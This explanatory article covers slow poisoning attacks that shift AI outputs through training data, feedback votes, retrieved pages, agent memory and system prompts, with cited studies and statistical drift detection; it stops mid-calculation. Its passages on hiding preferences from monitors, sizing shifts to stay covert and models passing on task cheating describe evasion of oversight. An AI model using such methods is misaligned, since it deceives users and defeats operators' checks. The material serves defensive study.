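# Slow, low-visibility attacks on AI systems: why they are hard to detect and how monitoring can catch gradual shifts in output

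## What a slow attack on an AI system is

An attack on an AI system is an attempt to make it behave in a way its operator did not intend. Many familiar attacks take a single step, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules or an altered image that a classifier mislabels. A slow attack is a deliberate series of small actions that would each pass inspection alone but together move the system's outputs in a direction the attacker has chosen. The actions might be posting product reviews or web pages, voting on a chatbot's answers, or making small edits to its instructions. Most are forms of what security researchers call *poisoning*, which means placing material in the data a system learns from, retrieves or remembers in order to change its behaviour.

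Suppose customers ask a shopping assistant that runs on a language model to choose between two equally good products, A and B, and it names A in 50% of its answers. The model gives each possible continuation of the text a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two customers who ask the same question may get different answers. A system's *output distribution* for a question is the probability of each possible answer, here 50% for A and 50% for B. The seller of A wants to raise A's share to 55% or 60% without anyone noticing.

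(The even start is an idealisation. In the experiments of *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of brand bias in three commercial models, well-known brands took every recommendation when the products looked identical, though this dominance vanished as soon as any difference in quality appeared. Two equally obscure makers fit the example better than a famous one and a newcomer.)

Three conditions make the seller's campaign a slow attack. The first is that each action passes inspection on its own. A reviewer who looks at one product review, one rating or one stored note finds no reason to reject it. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned training example looks ordinary and correctly labelled even to a human expert. Whether an action passes depends on who or what inspects it. A better filter can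 reject actions that were previously accepted, and the attacker then has to make the actions smaller or find another route.

The effects must also add up. For training data, there is a rough mathematical reason to expect this. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, each poisoned example makes its own additive contribution to the attacker's goal, to a first-order approximation. The poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, unlike ordinary examples, which push it in many. Effects can also combine in ways other than simple addition. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting changes caused by an AI agent's memory, cites an attack called MemCollusion that assembles individually harmless fragments into a harmful whole.

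The attack shifts the assistant's output distribution for questions that ordinary users ask. "Buy A" was always a legitimate answer and still is. A reviewer who reads answers one at a time, looking for falsehoods or offensive content, will find nothing, because the only evidence is how often A appears across many answers.

Slowness follows from these conditions, although none of them is about time. An attacker limited to innocuous actions needs many of them, and one who wants to stay unnoticed has reason to spread them out.

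### Cases at the edge of the definition

The 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from a crowd, but it was fast and visible. Microsoft released Tay in March of that year for 18-to-24-year-olds, and it learned from its conversations on Twitter. It was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users, which would match the definition in one respect, that many people each contribute a little on purpose. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that some of the tweets came from users who asked the bot to repeat their words. Almost any inspection would catch a request to repeat a racist sentence, and each such request produced its own offensive tweet without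 help from the others. Only the messages that Tay composed itself could reflect an accumulated effect, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. In either case, one tweet was enough to show a reader that something had gone wrong.

It is harder to say whether a backdoor counts as a slow attack. The attacker trains a model to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears in the input. Each poisoned example may look harmless, and the effects accumulate during training, but the output distribution stays the same for every question without the trigger. Someone who samples the shopping assistant's ordinary answers will keep measuring 50%. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models, consider backdoors harder to detect than a consistent bias because evaluators can uncover the bias by prompting the model repeatedly on the sensitive topic. Their example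 is political bias, where evaluators know which topics to try. No standard evaluation covers every pair of vacuum cleaners, so a commercial bias of five percentage points may not be easier to detect than a backdoor.

The two kinds of attack also overlap when the trigger is common. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, and does so rarely enough that the rate of flaws stays within the normal range for AI-written code. For American programmers, this attack is also a shift in the model's output distribution.

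A single false web page falls outside the definition more clearly. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Gizmodo noted that so little had been written on the topic that one page could dominate it. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). The attack took only one action, and anyone who checked the claim would have found it false.

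One more page has less effect in a crowded market, so sellers have a reason to write many. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain cited a study which found that when people ask ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, roughly 44% of the time it cites a blog post in which a company ranks itself first. Each such list is ordinary marketing, but it is a slow attack if the seller of A arranges for fifty of them to appear on apparently unrelated sites. The assistant's answers may shift just as far without any coordination if fifty sellers each write one list about themselves.

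An ordinary model update can also shift the output distribution. Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the shopping assistant, and the new one names A in 56% of answers because its training data happened to contain more praise for A. As in a slow attack, the effects of many harmless documents added up, but nobody intended the shift. A change in the output distribution over time, whatever its cause, is called *drift*. All successful slow attacks produce drift, but most drift has nothing to do with an attack. The operator could not tell from the answers alone whether an attack had caused the change.

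### Where a slow attack can enter

The material that shapes an assistant's answers comes from several sources, which differ in who can access them and how long a change to them lasts.

Attackers can tamper with *training data* at two stages. Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone who can publish can try to get material included. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", since an outsider cannot control whether the material survives filtering or influences the model as intended. Developers then refine the model on smaller, mostly private datasets that usually only insiders can reach. In both cases the effect ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and remains until the developer trains it away or replaces the model. The attacker may have spent a year placing documents, but the effect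 reaches the operator all at once when the new model goes live, along with every innocent change in that release.

*User feedback* is a route open to anyone with an account if the developer trains on users' ratings. Banerjee and Aarne mention repeated thumbs-up votes for biased answers as a way to shift a model gradually without breaking into anything. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker, a small open model picked a false statement about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings. Commercial systems may also have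 safeguards that the researchers could not test. Where the method does work, the change is again in the weights, so it reaches every user.

*Retrieved documents* are the pages, reviews and product listings that an assistant looks up when it receives a question and adds to the model's input. Anyone who can publish or edit such a document can try to influence the model's answers, including any customer who can leave a review. The influence can begin within hours, as it did for Germain, and it lasts as long as the document stays available and the search step keeps selecting it. Removing the document ends its effect on later answers, unless a copy has already entered training data or memory.

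*Agent memory* is the notes that an AI system stores in one session and reads in later ones. An outsider can influence it by getting the assistant to read their text, for instance through a link, an email or a web page that the user asks it to summarise. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies instructing AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". These were attempts, and their success varied between assistants and over time. Users can often view and delete such notes, but they may not think to check.

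How long a planted note keeps working is less clear. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that hides a few poisoned records among many good ones and gradually shifts an agent's habits. According to the paper, the compromise lasts until somebody purges or replaces the memory store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect over time in five memory systems. The researchers inserted one instruction into one document or message that an agent read, then let the agent carry on with other tasks. The instruction influenced later sessions in all five systems. Over sequences of up to 60 tasks, its effect faded in four systems and held steady at about 15% of tasks in the fifth. When the researchers first filled the memory with around 50 ordinary conversations, the agent followed the instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks, and never followed it in one system.

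The two accounts are compatible, since a note can stay in the store while the agent retrieves newer notes instead. But Yang and colleagues planted one instruction per run, so their experiments don't show how well a series of mild notes would work, each one renewing the last. Memory also usually belongs to one user, so the seller of A would have to reach a great many customers before the assistant's overall share changed.

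*The system prompt and other configuration* are the most direct and narrowest route. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions and is placed before every conversation. Other configuration includes the choice of model and the rules for ranking search results. Employees and contractors with the right permissions can change these, as can anyone who steals their credentials. A change immediately affects all conversations and lasts until someone reverses it.

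On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and for several hours Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. On 16 May, xAI said the change was unauthorised, the same explanation it had given for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). The company also promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This was a single crude edit with an obvious result, so it was not a slow attack. An attacker with the same access could instead tell the shopping assistant to give slightly more weight to some feature that A happens to have, and users would have much less to notice.

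All of Microsoft's cases of memory tampering involved real businesses promoting themselves, and a website owner can get the technique by installing a plug-in. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because tampering with a frontier model takes a lot of skill for little money. That may well be right for training data, but it does not apply to memory.

### What the operator can observe

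The operator of the shopping assistant may never see the seller at work, but can compare the assistant's recent answers with a *baseline*, a record of earlier behaviour. The baseline might be several thousand answers from January, when A's share was 50%. It needs protection too, because an attacker who can influence it can make the monitor accept the shift. The "boiling frog" experiments of 2009 did this to a detector of unusual network traffic.

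A's share of a sample also varies by chance. Even if its true share is still 50%, about one in seven samples of 100 answers will contain A 56 times or more. An operator who raises the alarm at 56 will therefore raise many *false alarms*, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed. People who receive too many of these stop investigating alarms.

While the monitor waits for stronger evidence, the attack keeps affecting customers. Suppose the share rises to 55% on 1 March and the monitor raises the alarm on 20 April. The *detection delay*, the time from the start of the change to the alarm, is 50 days. If the assistant answers 1,000 such questions a day, about 2,500 customers who would otherwise have heard "B" will have heard "A" by then. With the same stream of answers and the same test, a more sensitive setting shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

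When the alarm comes, the operator must answer three questions. The first is whether anything has changed or the alarm is due to chance. If the change is real, the second is what caused it, which could be a new model, a batch of reviews, an edited prompt, or a change in what customers are asking. The third is whether anyone intended it. Answering one question does not answer the next. An operator can be certain that A's share rose and never learn why, or can trace the rise to two hundred new reviews and still not know whether the seller paid for them or two hundred customers liked the product.

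## How harmless-looking inputs add up to a shifted output

Suppose the seller of A did pay for those two hundred reviews. A moderator read each one and approved it, the assistant began to retrieve them, and A's share of the recommendations rose. The argument for why this can happen has three premises:

- Filters inspect inputs one at a time.
- A model, a search index or an agent's memory combines many inputs.
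- The combined effect can depend on a property of the whole set that is invisible, or nearly invisible, in each member.

If all of these hold, a set of inputs can do harm even though each one passes the filter. In the reviews example, the property is how many reviews favour A, which nobody can learn by reading a single review.

Reviews are an easy case, though. It is less obvious that a few hundred documents can affect a language model trained on billions, or that a dataset can pass on a preference without mentioning the thing preferred. Some filters also look at more than one item at a time.

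### What a filter can see

Most filters check items one at a time. A review site approves or rejects each review as it arrives, and a developer's data filter scores each document and then keeps or drops it. These filters can miss evidence that is spread across many items. Suppose each of the seller's 200 reviews has some feature, such as a turn of phrase, that is 1.05 times as common in paid reviews as in genuine ones. In a single review, the feature is very weak evidence, and a moderator who acted on it would reject honest customers nearly as often as paid ones. But if the features are independent of one another, their ratios multiply, so the 200 features together are 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely to occur if all the reviews are paid as if all are genuine.

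To use that evidence, the moderator has to know which reviews belong together. They could group the reviews by something unrelated to the suspicious features, such as the date the accounts opened. Searching a hundred thousand reviews for 200 that share those features wouldn't work, because any hundred thousand honest reviews also contain 200 that share them.

How much a single item reveals also depends on what the inspector already knows. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two attacks that another team had designed to get past monitors that check one item at a time. In these attacks, harmless-looking variations in a model's answers encode hidden information. For each attack, the researchers mixed 1,035 coded examples with 1,035 ordinary ones and had GPT-5, a language model, judge them with the codebook in hand. GPT-5 removed every coded example and kept every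 ordinary one.

### How many documents it takes to affect a model

If the seller plants 250 web pages and the model learns from hundreds of billions of words, his pages are a tiny fraction of the total. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a small fraction can still affect a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights) each. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, each of which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

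The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers measured success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is and is very high for random words. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models showed an increase of more than 200.

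The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team *fine-tuned* existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the attack worked.

Dilution is therefore weaker protection than one might expect. But the seller of A faces a different problem from the one Souly and colleagues studied. Their poisoned documents contained long stretches of gibberish, which a filter could look for, and the models misbehaved only when the trigger appeared. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

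A fixed number of documents may also not be enough to cause an untriggered shift. The trigger phrase never appears in ordinary text, so nothing else in the training data teaches the model a different response to it. But ordinary text does include comparisons of vacuum cleaners, and every honest comparison of A and B counteracts the seller's pages, so the proportion of planted text probably matters.

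Draganov and colleagues gave a model a preference that needed no trigger, and found that the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. They measured this by fine-tuning one model towards one target. Their poison was also subtler than gibberish, so the missing trigger may not fully explain the result. If the proportion is what counts, the seller has to supply a noticeable share of everything the model reads about A and B, though for two obscure vacuum cleaners that could be only a few dozen pages.

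### Preferences with no visible source

The most surprising support for the argument comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

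A list such as "412, 533, 654" can pass a teacher model's love of cats to a student model, but no human moderator could find that preference in the numbers. If several teachers with different favourite animals continue the same lists, always choosing the most probable next token, their outputs are nearly identical and differ only at scattered points called divergence tokens. When the student's training ignores those tokens, most of the effect disappears. A defender can find them only by comparing one teacher's output with what other teachers would have written, which is impossible with just the one dataset.

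The effect depends on the teacher and student models being closely related. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the transfer fell to almost nothing. Nief and colleagues found it fragile even between copies of one model. In the open models they tested, it occurred when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, Qwen named the wolf in about 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 13% when the test used none.

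*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, a new skill and a tendency to cheat on tasks can also pass from teacher to student, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up. A seller who posts reviews for an unknown model to read gains little from this effect, while a developer who trains each new model on text from the last one is more exposed to it.

Filtering has had mixed results. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each number list contributed to the student's preference, regardless of what the list looked like. The method worked well for a model with a planted liking for dogs. The 30% of lists with the highest scores were enough to reproduce the whole effect, and training on only the lowest-scoring lists left the model naming dogs less often than it had before training. The method worked less well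 for elephants on the same model. In one of the other two models, scores for whole lists were almost useless for every animal except the dog. The paper found no consistent explanation for these differences.

These methods also require the operator to know which bias to look for, since they start from examples of the model naming the animal in question. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same restriction in other earlier methods. An operator can supply such examples if they already suspect a bias towards A, but not if they sell ten thousand products and suspect nothing in particular.

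*Phantom Transfer* comes closer to what an attacker would want, because the hidden preference passed between unrelated models and the training data consisted of ordinary questions and answers. One example converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, and another defines an API as "A software intermediary". After fine-tuning on data with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named him in 80% of its answers to questions about favourites. With data favouring the United Kingdom, it named that country in 50%. Models trained on clean data almost never gave these answers. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. With a smaller Reagan dataset, one student model reached 96% and another only 6%.

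Filtering the training data hardly helped, even when the researchers told the language model screening it exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. GPT-4.1, trained on the screened data, still named Reagan 64% of the time and the United Kingdom 56% of the time. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The attack also survived four methods that looked for unusual clusters in the dataset as a whole. However, every example in these datasets came from the biased model, so those methods had no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples with.

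Another test suggests that individual answers contained a little evidence of the poison. The researchers trained a classifier on samples of the poison and had it sort single answers into five groups, one clean and four with different hidden preferences. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Three of the four attacks survived when it was used to filter answers one at a time, but it could judge a whole dataset much better. If it is equally accurate for all five groups, it will correctly label about 300 of 1,000 answers from one dataset, while guessing would give about 200, plus or minus 13. However, few defenders have the samples of the poison needed to build such a classifier.

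The preference was easier to detect in the finished model. The researchers tested a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, by asking direct questions such as what its favourite thing was. A judge flagged something odd in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned model, against 30% for an unpoisoned one. Petri, an automated auditing tool that holds longer conversations with the model, scored the two about the same. Direct questions worked much less well once the researchers tied the preference to a trigger.

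### How retrieval adds up

An assistant that looks documents up combines them anew for every question. Suppose the shopping assistant draws five reviews at random from a pool of 1,000, half of which favour A and half B, and recommends whichever product most of the five favour. It will name A half the time. If the seller adds 111 reviews in favour of A, 55% of the pool favours A, and the assistant names A in 59% of its answers. If it read fifteen reviews instead of five, it would name A in 65%. Reading more reviews makes this assistant more sensitive to a small tilt, because a bigger sample reflects the pool more closely and the rule turns any majority into a full recommendation. Real language models don't count votes like this. An assistant that recommended each product in proportion to its share of the sampled reviews would name A 55% of the time, however many it read.

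In Germain's hot-dog test for the BBC, the chatbots had almost no other sources to combine with his page, because hardly anyone else had written on the subject. In his article, which the Namibian Sun reprinted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*, he says that he based his ranking on a championship that does not exist and mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part. Google repeated the claims in Gemini and in the AI-written summaries above its search results, and the chatbots sometimes added that the page might be a joke. The test is good evidence that retrieved text can reach users quickly and with little checking, but it does not measure how many pages it would take to change an answer on a topic that thousands of people have written about.

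According to India TV's *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*, search consultants told the BBC that people use fake content to push chatbots towards particular products. Google has since written into its spam policy that manipulating AI search results breaks the rules, though it says this clarifies what it was already doing. Researchers have noticed some chatbots adding warnings or skipping doubtful sites. As search engines get better at filtering, manipulators move to social media posts, influencers and video.

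### How memory adds up

A planted memory can look innocent even when the document it came from did not. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing page that causes an assistant to remember that "the user prefers Brand X drinks". A careful reader could spot the instruction in the page, but the stored note looks the same as a real preference, so a filter that checks only the memory store has no basis for flagging it. Microsoft also caught 31 companies planting recommendations through hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Anyone who read the prompts could see their purpose, but a user who later came across a note calling a company trustworthy might assume it was their own.

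Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In the worst cases, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 stored 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change an agent's actions. In tests of conversational behaviour, measured from the document through to the later conversation, the assistants behaved as the attacker intended 41% to 74% of the time. Some defences reduced the storage rate, but they worked unevenly across models and against attackers who adapted.

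These figures are far higher than the roughly 15% of later tasks in which Yang and colleagues saw a lasting effect. Differences in method probably account for much of the gap. Pulipaka and colleagues designed their later conversations to test whether the false memory affected the replies, while Yang and colleagues gave the agent a sequence of ordinary tasks. For a note about vacuum cleaners, the higher range is the better guide to what happens when the user asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the lower figure is the better guide to how often the note matters overall.

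Both teams planted one item per test, and there is less evidence about combinations of notes. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark called MemPoison, in which filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called MemForm, in which an agent's behaviour changed with which experiences it retained or the order in which it consolidated them, even when every experience was valid. An attacker who could influence only which true things an agent remembers would therefore have some control over what it does. Lin and colleagues also suggest, but do not measure, that a cluster of slightly biased memories may cause an agent's behaviour to drift long before any single entry sets off a safety classifier.

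Memory systems can strengthen a claim without further help from the attacker. In another test that Lin and colleagues summarise, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers questioned the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. A mild remark in a review could come to be recorded as fact in the same way.

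### How much of the evidence is about slow attacks

Most of these effects were quick, triggered, or both, which is a fair objection to using them as evidence for slow attacks. Souly and colleagues studied a trigger. Subliminal learning and *Phantom Transfer* produced shifts without a trigger, but each did so in one round of fine-tuning, in most cases on data that came entirely from a biased model. Germain needed one page and one day. The closest match may be the vote-planting experiment of Hillel and colleagues, but it used a small model, a single round of training and an invented animal about which the model had no earlier knowledge. The "boiling frog" experiments proceeded by small steps but did not target a language model. None of these studies gradually shifted a large language model's everyday answers over weeks or months.

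How much this gap matters depends on the attack route. An assistant that retrieves reviews can only use the ones available when the customer asks. If 111 extra reviews shift its answers, it makes no difference whether they arrived in one afternoon or over a year, unless the search step ranks recent ones higher. A quick experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about a slow attack through retrieval.

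Much the same holds for a model trained from scratch, because the developer collects the documents first and the model learns from whatever they contain. Souly and colleagues also varied how widely they spread the poisoned examples across a training run. For a given number of examples, spreading them out did not weaken the attack, and packing many into the same training step made it somewhat less efficient.

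The inference is weakest for systems that keep learning, such as from user feedback or through agent memory, because the attacker's early contributions may fade before the later ones arrive. Continued training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, and most of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested used the planted instruction less over time. However, Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which later memory updates renew the planted content. A slow attacker would have to add influence to these systems faster than it fades, and neither rate is well known.

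Small shifts are also harder to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 went from almost never naming Reagan to naming him in 80% of its answers, while the seller of A would be content with a move from 50% to 55%. Draganov and colleagues asked each model about 50 questions per target, which was plenty to detect a change as large as the one in GPT-4.1. But with 50 answers and a true share of 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured share by about seven percentage points, so a test of that size would usually miss the seller's five-point shift.

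## How small a shift statistics can detect in time

The operator of the shopping assistant can collect far more than fifty answers. When A's true share is 50%, its share in a sample of n answers is typically off by about 0.5/√n, the *standard error*. For 400 answers, that is 2.5 percentage points. To tell a shift from 50% at three standard errors, the operator needs 900 answers for a five-point shift, 5,625 for a two-point shift, and 562,500 for a 0.2-point shift, because dividing the shift by ten multiplies the number of answers needed by a hundred.

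That calculation works for an operator who takes one sample and compares it with a known figure. Monitoring all year is harder because the attack could begin on any day, and each additional day brings another chance of mistaking random variation for an attack.

### False alarms against delay

Suppose the assistant answers 400 such questions a day, so the daily standard error is 2.5 points. The operator raises an alarm on any day when A's share is at least 57.5%, which is three standard errors above 50%. Chance alone will trigger this alarm on about one day in 741. This average time between alarms when nothing has changed is the *false-alarm interval*, written as γ (gamma) in the mathematical literature.

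Now the seller of A moves the true share to 52%. The alarm line is still 2.2 standard errors away, and the daily share crosses it on about one day in 72, so the average delay is 72 days. Lowering the line to 55% would cut the delay to about nine days but cause a false alarm every 44 days on average.

Daily rules of this kind, known as Shewhart charts, are common in factories because they are simple. In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out that these charts lose information by ignoring past observations. Under the three-sigma rule, a share of 54% today triggers no alarm, even if it was also 54% on each of the last ten days. For a given false-alarm rate, though, the rule has the best chance of catching a change on the day it occurs, which is useful against a crude attack but not against a slow one.

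### How much evidence one answer carries

To use past answers, the operator needs a way to add up the weak evidence each one gives. Suppose the operator wants to know whether A's share is still 50% or has risen to 52%. An answer that names A is 0.52/0.50 = 1.04 times as likely if the share has risen, and an answer that names B is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96 times as likely. These ratios multiply across independent answers, just as the ratios for suspicious phrases multiplied across reviews. It is easier to add their natural logarithms, which are +0.0392 for each A and −0.0408 for each B.

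The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average contribution of one observation after the change has happened. If P is the distribution before the change and Q the distribution after it,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln( Q(x) / P(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. For the two-point shift,

D = 0.52 × 0.0392 − 0.48 × 0.0408 ≈ 0.0008 per answer,

or 0.32 per day at 400 answers a day. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, but for small shifts the two directions nearly coincide. Here they are 0.000800 and 0.000801.

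For a small shift away from 50%, D is close to 2δ², where δ is the shift as a fraction. A 0.2-percentage-point shift therefore provides about 0.000008 per answer, a hundredth of the evidence from a two-point shift.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum test, or *CUSUM*. It keeps a running total W of the log ratios and never lets it fall below zero:

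W(new) = max( 0, W(old) + ln( Q(x) / P(x) ) ).

The operator raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the operator updates the total once a day. It stands at 1.10, and 212 of today's 400 answers name A. The day's evidence is 212 × 0.0392 − 188 × 0.0408 = +0.64, so the total rises to 1.74. If only 190 answers name A tomorrow, the evidence is −1.12 and the total falls to 0.62. Another day like that would take the total to −0.50, so the operator would record zero instead.

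The floor at zero matters because the attack could begin at any time. While A's share is 50%, the sum drifts down by about 0.32 a day. Without the floor, a year with no attack would leave it more than a hundred units below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before anyone noticed an attack. With the floor, the sum stays near zero until the attack begins and then starts to climb.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation. The change is invisible in a plot of the raw data. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects it after 60 more observations. A threshold of 1 would detect it much sooner, but it also gives a false alarm at observation 112.

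### Lorden's result for a fixed change

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, asked how well any test could do. Among all tests with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, he looked for the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable starting time and the least favourable data beforehand. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of his work, describe this as fundamental to the theory of detecting changes. Lorden showed that for a fixed change, as γ grows, the best achievable delay approaches

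ln(γ) / D,

and that CUSUM achieves it. George Moustakides later proved a stronger result, that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ of at least 1, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the work of the statistician T. L. Lai.

Chance alone can push the total up to a height h, but the time this takes grows exponentially with h, so a threshold of about ln(γ) is enough to keep false alarms γ observations apart. After the change, the total climbs by D per observation, so it reaches the threshold in about ln(γ)/D observations.

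For a fixed change, the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval. Increasing that interval from 1,000 days to a million only doubles the logarithm, so an operator can make false alarms very rare with a modest extra delay.

But the result holds for a change of fixed size as γ grows. Lorden had quality control and reliability in mind, where the wear on a machine part doesn't depend on the inspector's threshold, whereas the seller of A can choose how large a shift to cause.

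### An attacker who keeps the shift near the limit

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) models an attacker who knows γ and picks ever smaller shifts as γ grows. The operator has the best possible test, a CUSUM tuned to the exact shift the attacker chose. The change happens all at once and then stays constant, and the observations are independent.

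Everything then depends on the product γD, which is the average amount of evidence the attack gives off over one full false-alarm interval. There are three regimes:

- If γD grows without limit, the delay is about ln(γD)/D. The operator still detects the attack much sooner than the next false alarm would come.
- If γD settles at some positive number, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ.
- If γD shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself. (Strictly, it approaches γ times the ratio of the two KL divergences, which is 1 for small shifts in the shopping example.)

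Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker *covert* when the detection delay grows in proportion to the false-alarm interval γ, which happens in the last two regimes. A true alarm then comes hardly sooner than a false one. Making the test stricter would otherwise add only a modest delay, but an attacker who adapts can make the delay grow as fast as γ.

The proof must account for *overshoot*, the amount by which the total exceeds the threshold when it crosses. Older formulas for CUSUM left out overshoot and were only approximations. The paper shows that they become exact in the limit if overshoot vanishes as the shift shrinks. Overshoot is guaranteed to vanish if the ratio Q(x)/P(x) approaches 1 uniformly, which happens when the number of possible answers is finite, as in the choice between A and B.

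A shift of zero would be perfectly covert, but it would not achieve the seller's goal. The paper defines total damage as the delay multiplied by an increasing function of D. Its theorem uses D^ρ for that function, with ρ between 0 and 1, and assumes that the KL divergences in the two directions stay roughly proportional as they shrink and that overshoot vanishes. Under these assumptions, damage grows fastest, as γ^(1−ρ), when the attacker keeps D near 1/γ.

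For the seller, the natural power is one half, because damage is the shift multiplied by the number of days it lasts, and D is proportional to the square of the shift. The most total damage the seller can do then grows as the square root of γ. If the operator makes false alarms four times rarer, the seller can steer roughly twice as many customers before the alarm. According to Ramtin and colleagues, earlier research on hidden radio transmissions found the same square-root law.

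The result depends heavily on how fast the seller's gain grows with the shift. If the gain grew with the square of the shift, ρ would be 1 and the theorem would not apply. In the first regime, damage would be about ln(γD), which increases with the size of the shift, so the seller would do better with a large, brief push. A small shift is better only if many small gains are worth about as much as a few large ones.

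Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, had already studied a version in which observations arrive continuously and the delay formulas are exact. They found the transition at a shift of 1/√γ, measured in standard errors per unit of time. At exactly that size, the delay tends to 56% of the false-alarm interval. But the delay can be slow to approach its limit. For somewhat smaller shifts, of γ^(−3/4), it still differed from its limit by about 12% at γ = 1,000. At realistic values of γ, the most damaging shift was also somewhat larger than the limit suggests.

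### The shopping assistant in numbers

The operator with 400 queries a day decides to accept one false alarm every 1,000 days. For small shifts, the formulas in the 2026 paper give the threshold h and the average delay:

e^h − h − 1 = γD, and delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D.

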